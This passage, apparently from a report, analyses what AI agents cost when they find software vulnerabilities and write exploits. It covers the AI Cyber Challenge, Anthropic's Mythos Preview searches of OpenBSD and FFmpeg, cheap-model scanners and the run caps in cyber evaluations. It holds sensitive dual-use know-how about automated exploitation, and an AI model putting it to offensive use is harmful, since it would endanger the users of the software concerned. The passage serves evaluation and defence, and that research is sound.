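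Zhang and colleagues nevertheless think that a system which applied these simple techniques reliably under competition conditions would have finished in the top three. Nobody entered such a system, so this is a judgement rather than a result, but it is plausible given the finalists' mistakes, which extra model credit would not have corrected. The fuzzer found at least two flaws that all seven finalists missed. One planted flaw made the program crash only on the second execution, so systems that ran each input once discarded valid proofs. Another was visible only with a particular error-detection tool. Several teams had included that tool, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.

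### The flaws that needed more than fuzzing

The finalists found 22 of the 29 vulnerabilities that the fuzzer missed, eight in C code and 14 in Java. Every team except Lacrosse found between seven and 16 of them. Zhang and colleagues credit this mainly to language models, because these were the only major addition nearly all the teams had made to ordinary fuzzing. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain had added little else, but each still found several of these vulnerabilities.

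The kinds of flaws support this explanation. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges where the system had to examine a change to the code, and a model can read the change and work out what input would reach it. Directed fuzzing, a conventional technique that steers a fuzzer towards chosen parts of a program, has the same purpose. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug both used it, but every flaw they found in these challenges was also found by at least one team without it. Other flaws lay behind strict file formats, compressed data or mathematical checks. Random changes to an input almost never satisfy these requirements, but a model can often work them out from the source code.

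Better seeds may also explain some of the 22. The laboratory fuzzer started from the standard seeds, which were poor for Java, while five of the seven teams had collected better ones before the competition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better seeds, more time or a different fuzzer might have found more. But Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain had no such collections, so these can't explain what those two teams found. I therefore think the models are the main explanation, though their exact share is unknown because nobody ran the finalists' systems with the models switched off.

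Finding these flaws didn't necessarily require a large model budget. 42-b3yond-6ug found at least seven of them and spent $1,100 in total on models. It also had improved fuzzers and seeds collected in advance, so its results may not be due to the models alone.

Seven vulnerabilities went undetected by both the laboratory fuzzer and all the finalists. Some required a long sequence of cryptographic steps, in which the models' errors accumulated. Others were hidden behind a shallower flaw that made the program hang, and fuzzers kept triggering the hang and never reached the deeper code. More hours of the same fuzzing would probably have produced more hangs. A system could have temporarily patched the shallow flaw and continued, but none tried this.

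### Why the final can't isolate the effect of budget

The breakdowns are the biggest obstacle. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the Wireshark challenge in the third phase caused the breakdowns at both Trail of Bits and Theori, because its compiled files needed about 1 TB of disk space. They give 20.9 GB both as the total for its 47 harnesses and as the size of each, but only the size per harness is consistent with 1 TB. Theori's system also seems to have kept working on challenges from the first phase during the third. These explanations are informed guesses, because teams sent the organisers only part of their records.

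According to Lacrosse's own review, its central scheduler crashed when the machine running it ran out of memory. *PatchIsland* notes that one failed component can stop a whole system. Team Atlanta ran separate managers and overlapping bug-finding modules to guard against this, but its system still failed silently on every challenge from Apache POI, a Java library with seven planted flaws. So when a team missed a flaw, we usually can't tell whether its model lacked the skill, its budget was too small or its software had crashed.

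The flaws also varied in difficulty. Many of the later ones were easy to find because the organisers had designed the Wireshark challenges mainly to test patching and the removal of duplicates. A system still running by then could lower its average cost by collecting cheap proofs, an opportunity missed by systems that failed early after paying mostly for hard ones. The reward for early submission also gave teams little reason to save money for a long search.

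The final cannot be used to measure the effect of spending, mainly because each system ran once, with one budget. That would require running the same system on the same targets with different budgets, such as a tenth of the money and then ten times as much. The seven systems in the final differed in design, spending and luck all at once. Chin and colleagues also note that the final offered no way to attribute a result to any one technique within a system.

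The final provides upper limits on the spending needed to prove a flaw. When a system proved a flaw, its total bill was enough, at least on that occasion, and a smaller one might have been too. 42-b3yond-6ug's results show that a very small model bill, combined with cloud computing for fuzzing, can achieve a lot on targets with planted flaws and ready-made harnesses. The flaws that a team missed provide no lower limit, because no team ran out of model credits or cloud budget.

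The software for a better test now exists. Chin and colleagues' platform lets a user set a dollar limit on each system's model use and rejects any request that would exceed it, and they have moved Atlantis onto it. Zhang and colleagues considered comparing all the teams' techniques on one platform with controlled resources, but decided the model bills and engineering work would be too expensive for their study.

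## What AI developers and security companies report spending on real software

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge recorded what every finalist spent, including those whose systems broke down. Companies that search real software choose which searches to describe and which costs to count. When they give enough detail to calculate a cost per flaw, it is roughly $20 to $500, but these figures come from successful searches and leave out most of the human work.

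### Anthropic's searches with Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known figures come from Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released it only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, describes several weeks of using the model to look for zero-days, which are previously unreported flaws.

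In their simple scaffold, the model first scores each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Many agents then work in parallel, starting with the highest-scored files. Each runs in a container without internet access and gets a short request to find a vulnerability, focusing on one file. The agent reads the code, runs the program to test suspected flaws, and either submits a bug report with an input that triggers the bug or reports that it found nothing. Giving each agent a different file makes it less likely that they all report the same flaw. A final agent then judges whether each reported flaw is real and important.

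About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total, or under $20 per run. They uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely and produced several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means 40, the average cost was at most $500 per finding.

Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing audio and video, cost about $10,000. The runs uncovered a 16-year-old flaw and others, three of which the maintainers had fixed by version 8.1. Carlini and colleagues don't give the total number of flaws, so we can't work out a cost per flaw. For the operating system FreeBSD, they report the time taken but not the cost. The agents spent several hours scanning hundreds of files, found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote a working exploit for it.

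Most of these flaws are memory errors, which are easy to confirm. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops a program when it misuses memory, so a crash under the tool is good evidence that the flaw exists. The team reports no false positives on FFmpeg. Judging a flaw's severity takes more work. Outside experts reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%. However, Anthropic sends its experts the flaws that look most severe, so this agreement may not extend to the rest.

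### Why nobody could have paid only $50

The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed.

A made-up example shows how much money that knowledge can save. Suppose a program has 1,000 files, a run on one file costs $20, and a run on the file with the flaw has a 50% chance of finding it. A team that knows which file to examine needs two runs on average, which cost $40. A team that doesn't know works down its ranked list. If the file is 400th, the team has spent $8,000 by the end of its first run on that file. Each miss adds $20,000, because the team goes through all 1,000 files to run on that one again. The team misses once on average before it finds the flaw, so the expected cost is $28,000, or 700 times as much.

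The $20,000 in runs produced several dozen findings besides the OpenBSD flaw, so charging the full amount to that flaw would overstate its cost. The cost was at most about $500 per finding for a team that wanted all of them, but close to $20,000 for a team that only wanted flaws as serious as the best one.

Hindsight also affects which searches get written up. Carlini and colleagues chose their examples because the flaws were particularly interesting, and they could discuss few others, since over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched. The average cost across everything they searched could be quite different from the cost on OpenBSD, but they don't report it.

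### Could small, cheap models have found the same flaws?

Stanislav Fort is the founder of AISLE, a security company with its own automated bug-finding system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he argues that much of what Anthropic showed doesn't require an expensive model. He gave eight models only the vulnerable FreeBSD function and a note on where its input comes from, and asked them to assess its security. Each model had a single call and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

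The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b, another small open model, recovered the whole chain of reasoning, while Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure. The ranking changed again on Java code that looks vulnerable but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3 32B classified it correctly, but GPT-OSS-120b did not.

After a reader's challenge, Fort also tested six models on the patched version of the FreeBSD function. They wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of 18 runs, three per model. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both versions. A model that flags nearly everything will also flag the real flaw, so the perfect score on the vulnerable version is much less impressive than it looks.

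The main reply to Fort is that he had already done the hard part by picking out the function. One commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares searching a whole codebase to finding a needle in a haystack, and Fort's test to telling a needle from a single straw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that his experiment doesn't show that a cheap model could get the same results on a large codebase. Fort acknowledges much the same limits. His test relies on the same hindsight as the $50 run, since somebody has to know where the flaw is to pick out the right function.

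FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files. Running one of Anthropic's agents on each file to search for vulnerabilities, at up to $20 per run, would cost up to $700,000. Anthropic ranks the files first to avoid searching them all.

Fort answered with a second experiment. *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a program that sends every file to a cheap model, GPT-5.4-nano by default. The model writes a short security briefing on the file, then uses it to look for flaws. Further calls check each finding over several rounds and can search the rest of the code for evidence. The model can't run the code or decide where to look next.

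Fort's team ran this on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines, in ten hours. The model bill for that run, a scan of OpenBSD's kernel and all the tests on known flaws was under $100. That total is plausible, because reading FreeBSD twice at an assumed ten tokens per line takes 150 million tokens, which cost $30 at GPT-5.4-nano's price of $0.20 per million.

The scan left hundreds of candidates even after the model had filtered its own findings. The team ranked them by the model's confidence and closely examined the top 30 to 40, with help from coding assistants. Several were real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed at least one by the time Fort wrote, and its security team was still investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 were real or how long the review took.

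He also tested the scanner on the file that had contained Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw. GPT-5.4-nano found the flaw in two of three runs and GPT-OSS-120b in all three. Only one of 18 runs across six models reported the same flaw in the repaired file, so the extra rounds of questioning seem to have helped a lot. But the test shows only that the scanner flags the flaw when it reads the right file. In a full scan, the flaw would have been one of hundreds of candidates, and nobody would have looked at it if it had ranked below the top 40.

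Fort says this flaw cost Anthropic more than a hundred times what it cost him, but his comparison is poorly supported. He compares his costs with a price "in the tens of thousands of dollars", but Carlini and colleagues published no price for FreeBSD. The nearest figure is the $20,000 for OpenBSD, which also covered agents that ran the code and produced inputs to prove their findings.

The second experiment weakens the claim that a whole codebase is too expensive to search, because a cheap model can scan all of it for the price of five of Anthropic's runs. Much of the cost then comes from deciding which findings are real. If a scanner raised a false alarm on 1% of 35,000 files, it would produce 350 bad reports. At 15 minutes each, a reviewer would need almost 88 hours to dismiss them. At $100 an hour, that would cost $8,750, far more than running the model.

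PentesterLab (2026) describes a test whose results also favour reading all the code. The target contained a flaw with no public description at the time. Strix, an autonomous agent, worked for nearly 12 hours and used 60 million tokens without finding it, and frontier models found it only some of the time. A model running on local hardware, in a simple scaffold that read the code one file at a time, found the flaw in every attempt. It needed 120 million tokens, twice as many as the failed Strix run, but extra tokens on local hardware cost little beyond electricity.

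*Small models are better at cost-to-recall than large models like Mythos* (2026), whose author discloses a connection to the security company Hacktron, supports the case for cheap models with a hypothetical example. In it, a large model finds a flaw 90% of the time, and a small one finds it 50% of the time at a tenth of the cost. If runs are independent, four runs of the small model find the flaw with probability 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%, for 40% of the large model's cost.

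This works only for flaws that the small model has a realistic chance of finding. Fort tried his scanner on vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It reliably detected only a handful, and every model he tried missed some of them. The benchmark in Hacktron's *Why Mythos doesn't matter for us* provides little evidence about such flaws, because it tests models on two vulnerabilities that Hacktron had already found. The company also argues that buyers of ordinary web software will settle for a cheap setup that finds nearly all the critical flaws. That claim about the market could well be right, but it doesn't establish what small models can find.

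*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports a similar trade-off at XBOW, which sells automated security testing. Mythos Preview was the strongest model on XBOW's web benchmark, but when XBOW accounted for estimated running costs, it found that a cheaper model given more time could be more accurate for less money. Ziegler gives no dollar figures, so nobody outside XBOW can check the size of the advantage.

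AISLE, Hacktron and XBOW sell systems built around models that anybody can buy, so they benefit commercially if the system matters more than the model, while Anthropic benefits if the model matters more.

Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a common tool for transferring data, while Mythos Preview found one. Both searched the same software, but their budgets are unknown, so AISLE's higher count may reflect a better system or just a longer search.

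### What other searches cost

FFmpeg allows the closest comparison because more than one company has searched it for flaws. depthfirst's *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* reports finding 21 new flaws for about $1,000, or $48 each. The company's agent confirmed each flaw by running an input that triggers it. The post says eight of the flaws have official vulnerability numbers, but it lists nine. depthfirst had no access to Mythos Preview, and it doesn't name the model it used or give the number of runs or hours.

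depthfirst points out that it spent a tenth of what Anthropic did. Its cost per flaw could still be higher or lower than Anthropic's, since Anthropic never said how many flaws it found in FFmpeg. The 21 flaws do suggest that $10,000 of searching with a very strong model had not exhausted the program. Google's Big Sleep project had also disclosed 13 FFmpeg flaws before either search. But Anthropic may already have found some of the 21 and been waiting to disclose them.

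Less carefully maintained software is cheaper to search. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes a campaign by the security company TrendAI to find vulnerabilities in plugins for WordPress, the website software. WordPress has more than a million plugins, many of them maintained by one person. The campaign used about 222 million tokens on 95 tasks, or 2.3 million per task, and cost an average of about $20 per vulnerability. Researchers checked every finding by hand. Steven Yu of TrendAI cautions that the price depends heavily on code quality and might not hold elsewhere.

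Some researchers report the cost per run rather than per vulnerability. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports that one investigation of a medium-sized codebase uses about 10 million tokens and costs $150 with Anthropic's Opus or $30 with its cheaper Sonnet. The Opus figure looks high for recent versions. At the prices Fort lists for Opus 4.6, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, 10 million tokens would cost $150 only if half of them were output, and agents usually use far more input tokens than output tokens.

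The same post shows why a low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap run. Five runs with GLM 5.1, an inexpensive model from the Chinese company Z.AI, averaged 27 million tokens each because the model needed more cycles to reach the same conclusion. If nearly all of those tokens were input, a run would cost between $7 with full caching and $38 with none. According to APNIC, the cost was in the same range as Sonnet's.

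Other companies publish results without saying what they spent. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes a security agent formerly called Aardvark. In 30 days, the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) for its test customers and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. Where possible, it tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment. OpenAI doesn't give the cost or say how many of these findings people confirmed.

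XBOW's staff also tried Mythos Preview on open-source software and had "quite a few" new vulnerabilities to disclose after a week. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, the programme's partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month, and one of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 after an audit with the model.

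The table compares the main searches for unknown flaws.

| Search | Runs and time | Cost | Findings | How they were checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues: OpenBSD, Mythos Preview | About 1,000 runs; hours not published | Under $20,000 | One 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings | By a second agent; by experts for the most severe |
| Carlini and colleagues: FFmpeg, Mythos Preview | Several hundred runs; hours not published | About $10,000 | Total not published; three fixed in version 8.1 | By crashes under AddressSanitizer |
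| depthfirst: FFmpeg, model not published | Not published | About $1,000 | 21 flaws | By running a triggering input |
| Fort: FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels, mainly GPT-5.4-nano | One pass over FreeBSD in 10 hours | Under $100, including tests on known flaws | Hundreds of candidates; several real bugs | By close review of the top 30 to 40 for FreeBSD |
| Help Net Security on TrendAI: WordPress plugins | 95 tasks, 222 million tokens | About $20 per flaw | Zero-days in plugins | By hand |
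| OpenAI: customers' code, Codex Security | 1.2 million commits in 30 days | Not published | 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings | By automated tests where possible |
| Ziegler: open-source software, Mythos Preview | One week; runs not published | Not published | "Quite a few" new vulnerabilities | Not published |

### The cost of an exploit

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* warns against conflating them. The evidence that an expensive model is worth its price is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. According to Carlini and colleagues, Opus 4.6 produced working Firefox exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The small models Fort tested could discuss how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but he gave them no tools to build or test an exploit.

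Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. The team describes two of these exploits in detail. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The team picked these two because they best showed what the model could do. It gives no total cost for the 40 attempts, so the cost per success is unknown. If each attempt cost $1,000 and 21 succeeded, the cost per success would be about $1,900.

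Quantro Security reported a much lower figure in July 2026, according to Forkast. In a controlled research setting, agents produced a verified proof of concept at a median computing cost of $2.83 and in a median time of 11 minutes. A proof of concept may be far simpler than an exploit that takes full control of a hardened machine, so the gap of several hundredfold doesn't mean that Quantro found a much better method. The median also doesn't reflect how much the most expensive cases cost, so it is a poor guide to the total bill.

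### What the bills leave out

Failed searches are the hardest omission to correct for, because we don't know how many there were. PentesterLab's 12-hour failure is a rare published example. Carlini and colleagues mention another, in which Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but couldn't exploit any of them remotely even after several thousand scans. At the OpenBSD search's average of up to $20 a run, 3,000 scans would cost up to $60,000, though the scans also found flaws that the model could exploit from inside the machine.

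Published results can also omit repeated attempts. If a company tests several configurations and reports everything that any of them found, each configuration adds to the bill even if it finds nothing new. pwnkit's *Cost per Flag* (2026) makes this point about automated security tests, where a company can publish its combined success rate and leave out what the last few successes cost. Results also vary by chance. The security company Tenable reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs, so a single good run may not be typical.

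Paying people to check findings can easily cost more than running the model. If an expert spends two hours on a report at $100 an hour, that one review costs as much as ten of Anthropic's OpenBSD runs. The workload also grows with the number of doubtful reports, because each takes human attention and more tokens to dismiss. Cloudflare found that findings hedged with words such as "possibly" far outnumber the solid ones.

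In Anthropic's wider search of open-source software, reviewers judged 1,587 findings valid, according to company figures quoted by longform.social. That was 90.6% of the findings assessed, which implies a total of about 1,750 by then. The reviewers confirmed 1,094 as high or critical severity. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly to give them time to write patches. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* reports that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer five months into Project Glasswing. Anthropic describes independent human review as the step that limits the rate, so spending more on model runs would mostly have lengthened the queue.

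These figures also exclude development costs. Fort's $100 covers model calls over one weekend, but not the work of writing the scanner and its prompts, or the year AISLE had already spent building a larger system. Anthropic's scaffold is simple enough to have cost little, but the company's $20,000 figure excludes the cost of training Mythos Preview. An outside buyer wouldn't pay for training directly, but the developer has to recover that cost through its prices.

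Those prices are also uncertain. Carlini and colleagues say that the cost of one of the Linux exploits is based on standard API prices, but they don't say this for OpenBSD or FFmpeg. Anthropic used its own model and had promised partners up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Fort. OpenAI offered Codex Security free for its first month. Partners with free credits can run searches that would not be worth the full price. Tenable estimates that using Mythos Preview as a continuous scanner could cost about $41,700 a month for each full-time employee, or $500,000 a year, which it considers prohibitive.

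Outsiders can check few of these accounts. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports so it can later prove it had them in April, but a fingerprint can't show that a flaw is real or what it cost to find. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that the company asks readers to trust its numbers without the details. Withholding those details is reasonable while the flaws remain unpatched, but Anthropic could publish the number of runs, the failures and the spending for each target without helping an attacker.

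## The limits set in published cyber evaluations

Companies that search real software for vulnerabilities rarely publish their failed runs. Evaluators count failures because they fix the tasks, the number of attempts and the stopping rule before they start, but their stopping rules vary widely. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* allows an agent 2.5 million tokens on one kind of test and up to 100 million on another. Other evaluators stop their agents after 300 turns, 1,000 turns or two hours, and some publish scores without saying when the runs stopped.

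### Why evaluators cap runs

McFadyen and colleagues analyse 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs per task and a limit of 50 million tokens per run, so testing one model on the whole suite could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run, it could use at most 0.89 billion.

Agent time also adds up across tasks. ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents turn known flaws into working exploits, had 898 tasks in May 2026. With a two-hour limit per task, one attempt at every task takes up to 1,796 hours. Raising the limit to a day would bring the maximum to almost two and a half years. Evaluators can run attempts in parallel to get results sooner, but they still pay for every attempt.

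Caps also make models easier to compare. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit in its time-horizon series so that new models face the same conditions as old ones. It also keeps the limit because its tasks have become too easy. The longest takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, AISI needs tasks on which the model succeeds less often than that. Without the cap, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The cap makes the test harder, and AISI acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do.

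Evaluators used to lose little information by setting low limits. According to AISI, many older models stopped making progress early in a run because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long stretches. A larger budget mostly made their failed runs longer. AISI thinks this stopped being true of the strongest models in about November 2025.

A low cap can also be the right choice for some questions. Kassianik and colleagues want to know what a security team gets for its money, so they measure success at a fixed cost. McFadyen and colleagues see a use for both small budgets, which show what attackers with few resources could do, and large ones, which show what well-funded attackers could do. Problems arise when readers take a score from a small budget as the most a model can achieve.

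### The limits at AISI and Irregular

AISI's time-horizon series tests an agent with a simple scaffold on self-contained tasks that require skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI states the token limit as part of each result. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI doesn't say how many attempts the agent gets at each task or whether the scaffold uses compaction.

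For its study of larger budgets, AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and added compaction to keep long histories manageable. Irregular ran some of its private challenges for the same study, using a similar method and a limit of 1,000 turns. AISI concludes that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the tokens that evaluations typically allow. If that multiple is based on its own 50 million limit, typical limits are about 1 to 5 million tokens.

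The 71 capture-the-flag tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analyse come from AISI's tests with the 50-million-token limit. The agent was told whether it had solved the task, but got no hints about partial progress. Without confirmation that it has solved the task, an agent may stop after mistaking a wrong answer for the solution and leave most of a large token budget unused.

AISI's largest limit, 100 million tokens, applies to its cyber ranges. In one range, The Last Ones, the agent must reach a protected database in a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the agent starts without credentials and that AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent has the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and some additional tools, and its scaffold uses compaction.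 The network has no active defences, and the test assumes that the attacker already has access to it.

AISI reports ten attempts per model on the range, while McFadyen and colleagues use five. These samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely. Three successes in ten independent attempts, for example, give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. The Decoder reports two successes in ten attempts for GPT-5.5, and AISI's later post reports three. AISI doesn't explain the discrepancy, but a difference of one success is far too small to show that the model or the test had changed.

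### The limits in public benchmarks

Public benchmarks fix the tasks, but evaluators often choose their own limits. For Cybench, Kassianik and colleagues capped each run at $2.10 for most models and made three attempts at each of the 39 challenges. The agent had a command line, Python and compaction, and could submit up to three answers per attempt. They did not show the agent its remaining budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* used a limit of 2.5 million tokens on the same benchmark.

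*Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (harshitrathod, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of 35 Cybench challenges. The model solved every challenge on every attempt, so a larger inference budget could not have raised its score. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about frontier models.

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks drawn from real open-source software. In each task, the agent gets a high-level description of a weakness and has to reproduce the vulnerability. *Section 3*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports a score of 0.83 at "pass@1", the share of single attempts that succeed. Anthropic made one attempt per task. With this many tasks, the 95% margin of error on the average is only about two percentage points. But a single attempt can't show whether the model could not do a task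 it failed or was just unlucky.

CVE-Bench and BountyBench are also built on real software. CVE-Bench tests attacks on web applications, while BountyBench asks agents to detect, exploit and patch flaws for which companies have paid bounties. OpenAI has already retired CVE-Bench from its system cards, as it did Cybench, because its models had saturated it (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

Newer benchmarks require complete exploits, which are much harder. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and divides the path from reaching a flaw to taking control of the program into 16 steps. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's use of the benchmark in May. Each run allowed 300 turns, and every model used the same scaffold. The benchmark has two variants, with three attempts at each.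 In one variant, the scaffold warns the model when its turns are running out and encourages it to continue if it stops too early. Without that encouragement, an agent can fail with most of its budget unused, in which case a higher cap wouldn't help.

Cheng and colleagues report a two-hour limit on wall-clock time for ExploitGym. Every model got the same prompt, but each ran in the scaffold its developer recommends, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models. The results therefore compare models together with their scaffolds. A clock limit also favours models that run on fast servers, because they can generate more tokens in the same two hours.

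The third benchmark in Anthropic's May tests, SCONE-bench, covers 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The agent has to find a flaw in each contract and use it to steal funds in a simulation. Anthropic counted the best of eight attempts. Cheng and colleagues don't say when an attempt ends.

When an evaluator counts the best result, the number of attempts can affect scores as much as caps do. By the earlier formula, a model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 49% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts and an 83% chance in eight. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws. That figure combines both variants, so it counts the best of six attempts.

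An agent can also do more within the same limit when it knows more about the target. In ExploitBench, the agent receives the code, the patch that fixed the flaw and both the vulnerable and the repaired program. In ExploitGym, it also receives an input that triggers the flaw. Anthropic's agents on OpenBSD had to find such an input themselves, and most of the files they searched probably contained no serious flaw. An agent can therefore make much more progress in two hours on ExploitGym than in two hours of searching an unfamiliar program, even if it uses the same number of tokens.

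### The limits in system cards

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, and the cyber results in it influence how widely they release the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes the tasks and scoring in detail but gives much less information about when runs stop.

On ExploitBench, OpenAI made five attempts per flaw. If any attempt took full control of the engine, the model got full credit. Otherwise, OpenAI counted every step that at least one attempt had reached. The card doesn't give the maximum number of turns per attempt. Anthropic's results with 300 turns and three attempts per variant are therefore hard to compare with OpenAI's, even though both companies used the same 41 flaws.

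ExploitGym has also been run with different limits. OpenAI used an updated version with 869 tasks and set no time limit, while Anthropic had stopped runs after two hours. OpenAI capped the number of tokens, but the text of OpenAI's card doesn't give the figure. The card reports success as a function of output tokens, which is more informative than a single score because readers can compare models at the same token count.

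For SRE-Bench, in which agents work out how 262 compiled programs function without seeing their source code, OpenAI reports results for one attempt and for four. The token count for four attempts is the total across all of them, so it shows the extra compute used. The card also includes tests by Irregular, which reports that Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once. That result depends on how many attempts Irregular made, which the card doesn't state. The card also gives an average success rate of 59%, which more attempts alone would not raise.

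The least restricted tests in the card resemble an engineering team's campaign more than a benchmark. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and in an operating system's kernel. It had source code, standard security tools and web access, and could use up to 64 subagents. Experts supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working exploit for a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. The kernel exploit took less than 12 hours.

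OpenAI doesn't mention a time limit, a token limit or the number of attempts for these tests. The tests show that a run can still be productive long after a two-hour limit would have ended it. If every task took 29 hours, one pass through the 869 ExploitGym tasks would take more than 25,000 hours of agent time, so OpenAI could hardly run its whole benchmark suite this way.

Anthropic's recent system cards use many of the same tests. The cyber evaluations in the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 include ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. In Firefox 147, the model has to turn crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. According to hugobowne, Anthropic made 250 attempts for Mythos Preview, five at each of 50 categories of crash.

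When Google DeepMind (2026) presented Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July, it took competitors' scores from the competitors' own reports. A difference in protocol, such as one company allowing longer runs than another, would therefore appear in the chart as a difference between models. Google also tested the model on an evaluation, built by its Big Sleep team, that measures success on a single attempt at finding serious flaws in programs such as Chrome and Safari.

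Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on cybersecurity and on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. But in a review titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complains that the report often gives scores without enough information to tell what they mean.

### How a cap can look like a limit of the model

Evaluators often plot the share of tasks solved against the number of tokens used. The curve can flatten because further tokens don't help, but McFadyen and colleagues point out that it will also flatten if another limit stops the runs before they use up their token budget.

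In the earlier invented run, every turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, so the agent has used 2.55 million input tokens by turn 50. If the evaluator allows 10 million tokens but only 50 turns, no run can use more than 2.55 million. The curve must be flat from there to 10 million, even if the agent would have solved half of the remaining tasks with a few more turns.

The context window can act as a hidden cap in the same way. Without compaction, the invented run would fill a 200,000-token window at turn 100, after using 10.1 million tokens in total. An evaluator who raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens would see almost no improvement and might conclude that the model had reached the limit of its ability.

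Minor settings can also limit an agent. In the software tests that McFadyen and colleagues ran themselves, commands ended with an error if they took longer than 180 seconds. This would make it hard to build a large program or run a fuzzer, unless the agent runs the job in the background. They also stopped any call to the model after 90 minutes, but repeated the affected runs so that a slow server didn't count as a model failure.

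A dollar cap on each run can make an expensive model look weak. Kassianik and colleagues gave DeepSeek v4 Pro $0.75 per run on Cybench, and it solved 43.9% of the challenges. The cheaper DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% with a $0.80 limit applied to its recorded runs. Pro averaged 21 tool calls per run and Flash 96, because each of Pro's calls cost roughly ten times as much. Pro's average run used about three quarters of its budget, so many of its runs probably ended at the cap. Pro's low score may fairly measure what it can do for $0.75, but it is poor evidence that Pro is worse than Flash at security tasks.

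Refusals can make scores just as misleading. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% because it refused to continue in 106 of 117 attempts. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 and scored zero. Neither score measures the model's skill, and a larger budget wouldn't have prevented the refusals.

Evaluators can separate these causes fairly easily if they record why each run ended. They can then raise the cap and repeat the runs that reached it. AISI did this with GPT-5.5, which had failed one of the six longest tasks under the 2.5-million-token limit but solved it on every attempt without the limit. Repeating only the capped failures also costs much less than rerunning the whole suite.

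### What evaluators disclose

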